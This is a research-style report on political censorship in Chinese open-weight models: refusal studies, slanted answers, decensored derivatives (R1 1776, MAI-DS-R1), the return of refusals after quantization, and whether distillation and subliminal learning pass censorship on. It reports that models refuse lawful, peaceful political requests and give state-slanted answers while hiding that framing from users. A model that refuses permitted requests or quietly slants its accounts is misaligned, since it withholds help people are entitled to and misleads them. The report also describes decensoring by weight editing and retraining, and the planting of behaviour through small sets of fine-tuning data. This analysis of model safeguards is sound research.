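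Huawei reported that the new model avoided politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to illegal acts nearly 100% of the time in ordinary use, and that it lost only about 1% of R1's performance. When users disguised their requests, for example as role-play, the model avoided such content 40% of the time, which would be a good reason for a public service to keep a filter as well. These are the company's own figures, and the report does not give a separate one for political content.

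DeepSeek-R1-Safe also shows that a Chinese company can take published weights that are less censored than it needs and add the missing censorship itself, in the same way that a foreign company can remove censorship.

### Measurements on newer models

The 2026 studies find a lot of censorship in recent Chinese models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. In English, the four models together refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels.

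The models refused requests to mobilise other people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion (59.7% compared with 32.6%). They even refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 points, partly because the models more often deflected with heavily qualified advice or a referral to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The study also counted blocks by the platforms as refusals, so its figures combine the effects of platform filters and model weights.

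*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on information operations, compares how often 19 models comply with requests involving benign claims and requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest drop, from 96% compliance on benign claims to 18% on China-critical ones, while ten of the models dropped by less than 10 percentage points. Kimi K3's compliance fell by 64 points. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts outright, which can account for at most 27.5 of those points, so most of K3's drop came from replies that the visible filter did not block.

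Neither study shows a trend, because neither put the same questions to older versions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) provides the closest evidence of one. It tested small downloadable Qwen models from three generations, asking each model 16 pointed political questions in Chinese. A Google model then scored the answers, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party messaging).

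| Model | Release | Refusals | Average official-line score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Alibaba's newest models answered every question, but their answers got the highest possible score for following the party line. Someone who counted only refusals would therefore wrongly conclude that Alibaba had dropped the censorship. On comparable questions about Western countries, such as the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970, all of these models scored about 1 on the same scale.

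Sixteen questions are very few, and small question sets can mislead. In Frank's separate screen of 46 models, Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 points more often than Western ones when tested with eight questions, but only 9 points more often with 32. Frank also found that AI judges detect political evasion two to three times as often as human readers do. But the drop in Qwen's refusals does not depend on the judge, and human readers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Chinese as propaganda.

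On this evidence, trained-in censorship has not faded. In the small Qwen models, it has shifted from refusals to answers that repeat the official line, and has probably grown a little. DeepSeek's V4 models still avoid criticism of China, but nobody has compared them with R1 on the same questions, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has become stricter. Moonshot's trend is even less clear, because the low figure for Kimi K2 and the high one for K3 come from different tests.

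### From a refusal to the state

Chinese law requires censorship in general terms, but a particular refusal by a model may have causes other than a government order.

One possible explanation for refusals is ordinary caution about anything that looks sensitive. In the study by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, although no Chinese regulator supervises them. The gap for Chinese models was 62 points, so caution cannot explain all of it. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American ones at most 2.8%. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customers can't be the main reason for it.

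Skewed training data is a more serious alternative. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a large public training set for text that overlapped with state-scripted or state-curated news. They found matches in 1.64% of all documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. They then trained Llama 2, an American model, further on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Commercial American models also described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

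A model can pick up the official line from its training data without any instruction to its developer. Official phrasing is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate censorship, especially in Chinese. The state still influences the result, since it writes the articles and deletes the alternatives.

Training data explains other behaviours less well. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than where the model came from, whereas Chinese models should be far more open in English if training data were the main cause. Training data also doesn't explain why R1 censored so much more than V3. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the refusals of at least some models either. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's English questions accurately, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese.

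The remaining explanation is deliberate training by the company, which could follow a specific order or the company's own guess about what a regulator would punish. Guesswork would explain why developers under the same law differ so much. Human readers judged 88% of the Chinese-language answers from another Zhipu model, GLM-4-9B, to be accurate and none to be propaganda, while Qwen2.5-7B was accurate only 3% of the time. Guesswork would also explain why the models in Liu and colleagues' study refused 42% of anti-government requests that involved no organising, since a company that risks punishment for one bad answer and loses little by refusing a harmless question has reason to refuse too much. Three of the four models correctly labelled such requests as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could make the distinction that censors have made on social media.

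Timing is only weak evidence of a link to regulation. Pan and Xu note that of the four Chinese models they studied, ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate, at 10%, and was the only one based on a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. But that is a single model, and they say their study does not establish cause.

Documents are better evidence of state pressure than the models' answers are. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's own account of a 2025 campaign, in which the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. This shows a regulator pressing companies over both training data and filters. To find out who decided that a given model should refuse a given question, a researcher would also need the company's training examples and test questions, which open-weight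 releases seldom include.

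## Decensored derivatives and what remains in them

DeepSeek published R1's weights without the training data, so a company that wanted to remove the censorship first had to find out what the model censored. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, did this within a month of R1's release and published R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, in February 2025. Microsoft and others followed with their own versions. These models answer nearly all the questions that R1 refuses or deflects, but testers have found some of them repeating the Chinese government's line.

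### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity had experts list about 300 subjects that China censors. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company used the list to build a classifier that recognises prompts on those subjects in several languages, then used the classifier to collect about 40,000 user prompts. Perplexity described finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to them as one of its biggest challenges, and it has not disclosed exactly where the answers came from. It then trained R1 further on the prompts and answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, it released the result under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek had also used for R1.

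eWeek gives an example of the difference this made. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no financial forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis, including the risk that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, also reports that the model performed on par with R1 on several tests of mathematics and reasoning. These are the company's own results, and Microsoft later found that R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a set of mathematics problems in Chinese.

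In an outside check, Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API to ask R1 1776 their 10,030 English questions, all of which R1 had censored. R1 1776 refused none of them and gave no stock official answers.

R1 1776's answers were less reliable than the original R1's, however. Naseh and colleagues had found a way of prompting the original R1 to reason before answering, and it then gave full answers to 97.86% of the same questions. They compared the two models' answers to 600 questions, using two OpenAI models to judge which was more accurate. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 more accurate 58% of the time, and o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 rated both claims false and R1's account of his history correct.

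The comparison suggests that R1 already contained a good deal of information about the subjects it did not answer questions about, though AI judges make mistakes too and the margins are modest. Perplexity's training got the model to answer those questions, and may have made some of the answers worse.

### Compression can bring the refusals back

R1 has 671 billion weights. At 16 bits each they take up about 1.3 terabytes, so people often run quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely. An 8-bit copy needs half the memory.

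Rager and colleagues tested how storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 affects a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. They had the model produce its own lists of sensitive subjects, rather than using a fixed list of questions, then write six requests about each subject and try to answer them. They counted a subject as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. When they grouped the forbidden subjects into clusters, they found that the 8-bit copy refused ten politically sensitive clusters, while the 16-bit copy refused none of the ten. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the pro-democracy demonstrations, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer.

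A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was running a compressed one in its API. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through Perplexity's API, but they may have tested it after the fix or used the larger model.

A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers a plausible explanation. Retraining may have changed each weight by less than the gap between the values that the compressed file can store. If the file can store only multiples of 0.01 and retraining moved a weight from 0.520 to 0.523, both numbers round to 0.52 and compression erases the change. If many weights move by three-tenths of a step, only about three in ten round to a different stored value, and each of those changes by a full step, which is more than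 retraining changed it.

The post presents this as a guess and gives no measurements of how far the weights moved. It adds that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, so compression might push a retrained copy back towards the original. That could matter for the full-sized model, but it doesn't explain the result for the 70-billion-weight version, which is based on Meta's Llama.

By November 2025, Hugging Face listed 12 quantized versions of the full R1 1776. Users can't assume that these behave like the model Perplexity evaluated, although the result for the smaller model doesn't prove that they are censored. Users can find out only by testing the exact copy they will use.

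### Microsoft's version and other methods

In April 2025 Microsoft released its own retrained R1. The model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists about 350,000 multilingual training examples on subjects where users had reported bias, almost nine times the number of prompts Perplexity collected. Microsoft then tested the model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 blocked. It answered 99.3% of them, as did R1 1776. (The card's summary states that the model "blocked" 99.3%, evidently a mistake, since it presents the figure as a success.) Microsoft's model scored higher than R1 1776 for the relevance of its answers, and it kept R1's general reasoning ability.

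Microsoft also added 110,000 safety examples and reports that its model gave less harmful output than either R1 or R1 1776. A developer can therefore remove political refusals while strengthening other kinds of refusal. Microsoft still warns in the model card that the model may retain biases from R1 and its training data.

Developers can also remove censorship without retraining the model on new answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work in which researchers identified the parameters most closely associated with censorship and removed them by editing or compressing the model. They reported that the resulting models answered political questions without refusing and mostly kept their scores on standard tests. Compression can therefore remove censorship or restore it, depending on whether the developer uses it to target the censorship or just to save memory.

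Whatever the method, someone has to repeat the decensoring when the original developer publishes a new version. In late May 2025 DeepSeek replaced R1 with an update, R1-0528. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) found that the update gave many more answers that repeated the official view word for word. Perplexity had made R1 1776 from the January version, so a company that downloaded it did not get the improved model.

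### Refusal, slant and omission

Perplexity and Microsoft have largely removed refusals, at least in the copies they tested. It is less clear how much they have done about slanted answers and missing facts.

In March 2025 the research group China Media Project asked R1 1776 in Chinese about Taiwanese identity. The model answered that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times, as the original model would have. The group suspects that Perplexity tailored its retraining to people who write in Western languages. Naseh and colleagues, who would have counted such an answer as censorship, found none, but they asked in English. Compression is another possible cause, since Perplexity was still serving the compressed model in March. If China Media Project used that copy, its result does not show that the retraining failed in Chinese. The group calls its findings preliminary and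 doesn't report how often this happened.

The China Media Project got the same answer about Taiwan from an "uncensored" copy of R1. It argues that people who make such copies misunderstand Chinese information control, which both withholds information and steers readers towards an approved view. Training a model to stop refusing addresses only the withholding.

Omission is harder to fix, because some of it comes from training text that state censorship has already filtered. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this effect "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. Retraining can supply some of what is missing, but only on subjects the developer thinks of. According to China Media Project, R1's answers about natural disasters in China present government figures as infallible and the official response as effective and humane, and mention critics briefly or not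 at all. A list of 300 censored subjects could easily miss flood relief, which people in China may discuss quite freely.

Perplexity looked for overly sanitised answers, but its test covered the kind of subjects Perplexity had used in training. Microsoft measured whether answers were relevant, but a relevant answer can still leave out the main criticism of the government. *Six misconceptions about large language models* is probably right to call R1's censorship a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned.

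### Does a distilled model inherit the censorship?

A company can also use a Chinese model as the teacher in distillation. Whether the student inherits the teacher's censorship is a separate question, because the student has its own weights and may come from a company that never censored it.

DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama, using about 800,000 training samples. When Naseh and colleagues asked all six models their 10,030 questions, the models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen. The researchers think a few censored answers may have been included in the training samples.

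Rager and colleagues, however, got many refusals from the largest of the six distilled models, and Qiu and colleagues mention another study that found much more censorship in the distilled Qwen models than Qiu's team found in R1. The wording of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues took nine-tenths of their questions from Reddit and Twitter. R1 refused these less often than the shorter questions written by GPT-4o, and more often answered them with the official line. But wording can't be the full explanation, because the largest distilled model censored only about 15 questions in the whole set, which included roughly 1,000 of the short ones.

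In July 2026 a San Francisco company called CTGT tested distillation with a newer teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, using its outputs to train a model for financial reasoning (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT then compared teacher and student on 152 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was about China and the other was similar but did not mention China. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. Overall, the censorship did not carry over to the student. For example, when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the teacher claimed there was no evidence of them, while the student said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

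CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* gives two details that help to explain this result. The training data contained nothing sensitive about China, and the student model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, did not share a starting point with DeepSeek's model.

The student's starting weights matter because of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* by altering the behaviour of a Llama and a Qwen model and training students only on the altered models' harmless outputs. According to CTGT, earlier research suggests that the effect should not appear when teacher and student start from different weights. CTGT's result is consistent with this, and the company plans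 to repeat the test with a student based on Qwen.

By contrast, the small Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained on 30 censored answers about Taiwan did learn to censor the subject.

| Student model | China-related material in its training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's six distilled models (Naseh and colleagues) | Not published; perhaps a few censored answers | Censored 0.15–0.30% of questions |
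| The largest of those six (Rager and colleagues) | Same model as above | Refused many Chinese political subjects |
| A small Qwen model (Naseh and colleagues) | 30 censored answers about Taiwan, added on purpose | Censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan |
| GPT-OSS (CTGT) | None that was sensitive | Censorship did not carry over |

The last two results are compatible because a student model readily learns censorship from examples of it, and the training data for CTGT's student contained none. A bank that distils a Chinese model's skill at pricing options into an American model probably runs little risk of passing on the censorship, but a company that distils general conversation, including questions about history and politics, would need to check the teacher's answers before training on them.

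The student model's origin may matter as well. Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, trained a model called Bespoke-Stratos-32B on R1's outputs. China Media Project found it more balanced than R1, but it still repeatedly produced the claim that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. China Media Project later described the company's models as built from both Qwen and DeepSeek, so the claim could have come from R1's outputs or from Qwen. CTGT's result can't show which source was responsible, because CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

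### Most developers have other priorities

Developers usually adapt Chinese models to work in another language or do a particular job. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 open models built on Qwen or DeepSeek that six companies had released in Japan by July 2025. They tested four of these, all derived from Qwen, along with 17 Chinese originals and four Llama models. They asked 300 questions in Chinese, taken from a Chinese test set for official content requirements, and searched the answers for phrases that indicate a refusal or a reservation, such as "I cannot answer".

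The Chinese originals refused or expressed reservations 40.7% of the time on average. Two of the four Japanese models never did, one did so 11% of the time and another 35.7%. The last two also gave answers that could have come from a Chinese official, for example that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China.

All four had further training on Japanese text. This may have unintentionally weakened the censorship in some of them, but Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why the results differed so much. Their numbers need to be read with care. A search for set phrases misses official answers that contain none of them. Many of the questions also asked for help with something dubious, such as spreading false information, and one of the Llama models refused or hedged on 21.3%. Japanese customers would also normally write in Japanese and might see different behaviour.

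*Guided Intelligence*, a later China Media Project report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, covers more countries. Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and foreign derivatives, and found none completely free of official Chinese framing. They usually asked each question three times and read the answers closely, so the report is better at showing what framing can survive than how often it does.

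One of the Japanese companies tested was Abeja, which builds on Qwen2.5 and has received government grants. When testers asked its model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it replied in Chinese after several attempts, and in one answer said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. In Malaysia, they tested NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users that Zetrix built on DeepSeek-V3 with technical help from DeepSeek. It gave a balanced answer in English to a question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. The adaptation had evidently hidden the original behaviour without removing it.

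Some developers have added their own political controls. China Media Project reports that the Indian company Ola appeared to have adapted R1 to answer sensitive questions about China but refuse to criticize India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5 that gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. NurAI combines Chinese and added controls, giving Chinese positions on Xinjiang and conservative religious advice on gay rights. A government or company that removes Chinese censorship may therefore have no interest in a model free of political controls.

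Other companies leave the models unchanged. China Media Project found another Indian company advertising an unaltered DeepSeek model as the country's first "sovereign" AI, even though the model's answers suggested that Himalayan territory claimed by India was Chinese. Nvidia hosted a version of DeepSeek whose answers described Taiwan's return to China as unstoppable, and left any changes to the developers using it. Colville and colleagues point out that few developers have the money, time and knowledge of China that retraining requires.

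Many customers don't care about the censorship. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes Reddit users who wanted a cheap, capable model and had no interest in Tiananmen or Taiwan. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses are more likely to need a model for questions like "Where is my order?" The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model as the base for its Composer 2, and users seldom ask a programming tool about Chinese history. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai were among the ten most-used developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, throughout the second half of 2025.

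CTGT's chief executive told Albergotti that financial companies hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases, partly because inherited censorship might distort assessments of subjects such as the Chinese property market. ChinaFile cites figures from the payments company Ramp suggesting that only about 0.1% of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek, but that figure excludes companies that run a downloaded copy or rent one from an American cloud provider.

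Demand for the decensored versions has been uneven. In one month late in 2025, R1 1776 was downloaded about 57,000 times from Hugging Face, and Microsoft's version 284 times. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on that marketplace has served Microsoft's model since 12 December 2025. Colville and colleagues note that the second most downloaded derivative of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the most popular Chinese models, is a "jailbroken" copy, so there is an audience for models with fewer restrictions. The copy's users may want it for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics.

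With R1 1776 and Microsoft's model, outside companies removed most political refusals from a very large Chinese model and kept nearly all of its ability. Nobody knows what share of the copies in use outside China are decensored because, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, no central source tracks where the models go. Most are probably still censored to some degree, since removal takes effort and many users never ask a political question.

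## Explanations for official tolerance of open release

Perplexity publicly explained why it retrained R1, and Chinese companies have kept publishing weights since then. Analysts usually say that the Chinese government tolerates these releases, but tolerance can mean three different things.

Officials may approve of open release because they want its benefits for China, in which case their approval will probably last as long as the benefits do. They may instead have judged the political risk acceptable, a judgment that would probably change if the risk grew. Or they may have made no decision, and releases continue only because no agency has taken on the job of stopping them. In that case, one scandal could produce a new policy within weeks.

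Official approval of open release in general is easy to find. ChinaFile reports that in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang promised that China would be "more open in sharing open-source technology and products". The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen took open source as its theme in November 2026. *以开源之钥 启互联新篇* (2026), a Xinhua report on the conference that the Supreme People's Court reposted on its website, lists the number of derivative models among the key indicators on which China leads. But neither Li nor Xinhua was talking about decensored copies, and an official can be proud of the download figures without having thought about what people do with the files.

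There is less evidence that official tolerance reflects a considered judgment. Webster argues that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so officials cannot have seen those releases as an unacceptable risk. That follows only if officials considered the question, and their inaction doesn't show whether they did.

### Who in China has discussed decensored copies

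Chinese officials, judges and scholars seem to very rarely discuss politically decensored copies in public. In March 2026, ChinaFile found no clear indication of whether anyone in the government was concerned about how easily people can remove the censorship.

The closest thing to a direct discussion took place in May 2026, at a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened. According to Cheung and Wang, Gu Lingyun, an academic at Peking University, worried there that nobody can recall or trace published weights. Decensored copies would be equally hard to trace, but Cheung and Wang don't report that Gu mentioned political content or that any judge shared the worry. Gu also described open weights as infrastructure with implications for national sovereignty, which does not amount to a call to stop publishing them.

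In intellectual property law, judges have treated the loss of control as a reason for leniency. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026) reports that under it, a developer who gives away code modules and discloses their functions and safety risks may escape liability when someone else uses them to infringe a right. Officials from the court's research office explain in a commentary that such developers owe a lower duty of care because they earn nothing from the licence and generally have little control over downstream users. The same reasoning could excuse a developer whose weights someone else has decensored, although the opinion does not extend it to that case.

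Scholars who want to limit publication tend to worry about dangers other than political content. According to Cheung and Wang's summary of his work, Huang Li would bar the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Zhang and Xu (2026) support open weights in *从代码开源到权重开放* but criticise licence terms that depart from the open-source tradition.

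Chinese officials' silence about decensored copies may mean that nobody in authority cares. It may also mean that officials find the subject awkward, since anyone who complained would have to say what the original models were trained to hide.

### The aim is to control what people in China see

One explanation is that the government wants to control what the public in mainland China reads, so copies abroad matter little to it. This fits well with the Interim Measures, which apply to services for the mainland public, and with the CAC's 2026 campaign, which dealt with apps, websites and datasets within its reach. The national firewall similarly blocks websites for mainland readers but leaves them online for everyone else. A regulator with this aim would treat R1 1776 like any other foreign publication.

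However, the government cares a good deal about foreign opinion. The content rules prohibit material that harms the nation's image, and Chinese leaders use the country's open models to win support abroad. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes how Beijing promotes "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its vision of global governance. The government therefore probably cares, at least somewhat, about what foreign users read about Xinjiang in the output of copies of China's best-known models.

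Chinese models also censor heavily in English. This might be meant to influence foreign users, but a company that trains one set of weights for both markets would get much the same result without intending it. Copies abroad therefore probably matter to Beijing to some extent, but the English censorship does not show that they matter enough to justify giving up open release.

A bigger gap in this explanation is that open weights also circulate inside China, and the firewall does not restrict files that are already in the country. ModelScope reports in *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (2026) that it has more than 170,000 models and 25 million users worldwide.

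### People in China can do little with a decensored copy

Drawing on conversations with Chinese and foreign AI experts, Webster explains why officials might not worry about copies inside China either. He is responding to the fear that open models will help dissidents get around state controls and start a revolt.

To threaten the Communist Party, dissidents would have to reach large numbers of people. The platforms where they could do that check users' identities and monitor what they post, so the authorities could probably trace the attempt whether or not it involved AI. Webster also counts the rules for hosted services and the censorship in the weights as obstacles. Someone could run a decensored model privately, but running the most capable ones at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster adds that if discontent grew too widespread for the state to repress,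 the government would be in danger with or without AI.

A senior engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people have the hardware to run the largest Chinese models at a scale that would threaten national security. The engineer added that the one actor that could, the United States, already has stronger models.

The argument about hardware is weak for political content, because a person does not need a model as large as Kimi K3 to find out what happened in 1989. On 31 October 2026 the company Interpretic AI published an altered version of Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as K3. Anoni.net's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports the results. Interpretic asked the questions from Pan and Xu's study in Chinese and had another language model judge the answers. The original censored 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions,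 and the altered version censored 4. In the same month another company, Hirundo, reported a similar drop for a 30-billion-weight Qwen coding model, whose share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on Hirundo's own set of 500 questions.

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A student in Wuhan could therefore run one in a dormitory, with no service filtering or logging the conversations.

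These results need some caution because both companies publish the altered models they were testing, and by 1 November anoni.net had found no independent replication. Interpretic did not name the model that judged the answers or explain its method beyond calling it a "targeted weight edit". It also warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, and small models tend to know less than large ones. Compression might bring back some of the refusals, as it did with the smaller version of R1 1776. Even if the true figure were several times worse than Interpretic's, the student would still get answers to most questions.

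The part of Webster's argument that still holds concerns identity checks and surveillance, which restrict spreading an answer much more than reading it. A revolt depends on the spreading. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refuse requests to mobilise people more often than requests that only express an opinion, which suggests that developers, at least, see organising as the greater danger.

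Chinese regulators seem to consider even private reading a risk, since they require chatbots to avoid prohibited content and refuse certain questions in private conversations. They may worry less about a decensored model on a laptop because it has one user, while a chatbot app can have millions. That user also gains less from the model, because anyone in China who downloads it from Hugging Face has already got around the firewall and could read Wikipedia instead. The risk would grow if people started passing the files to friends who have never got around the firewall.

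Recent Chinese proposals are probably not driven by fear of what people might read on their laptops. If officials thought mainly about containment at home, they would worry most about small models, because more people can run them. The proposals have the opposite priority. At the May roundtable, for example, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control, with the strictest for the most sensitive technology.

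### The gains outweigh the loss

Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open weights because they help with problems that China cannot solve quickly in other ways.

The most pressing reason for tolerating open release is China's shortage of computing power. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5% as much as the United States, which put it two years behind. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, compared with under $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers around the world improve the model on their own hardware. Webster mentions that a company with too few chips also struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model, and that publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users.

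Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Nvidia has a further advantage in CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Once the weights are public, any chipmaker can adapt its products to run the model well. Zhang and Xu describe open weights as a hedge against restrictions on computing power and a way to adapt domestic chips faster.

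Another explanation is foreign adoption. Cheung and Wang report that developers have posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on it. In a July 2026 podcast from the consultancy Trivium China, Kendra Schaefer argued that companies everywhere want cheap AI that they can control themselves, and that China is almost the only supplier. She argued that if Beijing permanently banned exports of open models, it would give up the most momentum that Chinese technology has ever had abroad. Zhang Huibin, one of the two scholars who wrote on open weights, expects countries that accept free Chinese models to also come to accept the technical standards and rules that go with them.

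The last benefit is offline use by the state. A ministry or bank that uses a foreign hosted model sends its data abroad and can lose access at any time. A Chinese host keeps the data in the country but can still cut off the service. A user with the weights can run the model on a closed network and train it on classified material, which matters most to the military.

Of these benefits, only foreign adoption and free improvement by outsiders depend on open release. DeepSeek could give its weights to the army or to Huawei under a private contract without publishing them. The two benefits that do require publication are large, but publication also gives the weights to people who remove the censorship.

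The government also probably did not plan the shift to open release. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese firm has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek's reasons for openness, given in its December policy, include faster research and outside scrutiny of its models. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support played a substantial role in the rise of Chinese open models but was not the only cause, and that nobody can count on it continuing. Officials may have embraced open models only after they succeeded commercially. Most of the evidence for the strategic benefits comes from company founders, scholars and foreign analysts, so it does not show that any official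 weighed those benefits against the loss of censorship.

Still, the two may conflict less than they seem to. Decensoring a copy removes one of the reasons CTGT's chief executive gave for financial companies' reluctance to use Chinese models, and the customer ends up using Chinese technology. A regulator who mostly wants foreigners to adopt Chinese models might therefore think that R1 1776 helps promote DeepSeek.

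### Most copies keep the official slant

A more cynical explanation is that Beijing gains influence from open release even if some people remove the censorship. Most users never retrain a model, and traces of the official line remain in some derivatives whose makers tried to remove it.

Slanted answers are harder to notice than refusals. ChinaFile describes how researchers at China Media Project got Qwen3 to list the points it would follow in an answer about China's international reputation. The list included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding "any negative or critical statements". A user who saw only the finished answer would not know the model had these instructions. Siyi Zhou, who worked on the audit of R1 with Qiu and Ferrara, told ChinaFile that people have come to treat language models as authoritative without knowing that some were trained on state propaganda.

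This makes influence possible, but there is little evidence that influence is a reason for the policy. Nobody has counted how many of the copies in use keep the slant or measured whether it changes what users believe, and many users never ask about politics. The slant also varies by language. SpeechMap, a public research project cited by anoni.net, found in May 2025 that the open Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English, and only inconsistently in Finnish. If this holds for other languages with little training data, the slant is probably weaker in many of the developing countries China most wants to reach.

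Influence abroad is more likely a side effect that officials welcome than their reason for tolerating open release. A government that valued the models' political slant abroad would presumably want to protect it, for example by telling developers to make it hard to remove or to forbid decensoring in their licences. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows any modification. The content standard does require tests of a model's raw answers, but it is meant for services in China.

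### Officials have not settled the matter

The government may also be pursuing both openness and control without having decided what to do when they conflict. People who hold this view often cite Xi Jinping's address to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, published in English as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026).

Xi first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI had to be "secure and controllable", and that governments needed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Near the end he called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not explain how anyone could keep a model controllable after its developer had published the weights. He did not mention censorship either, though he came closest when he called for shaping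 AI's values around "humanity's common values" and protecting the cultures of different countries.

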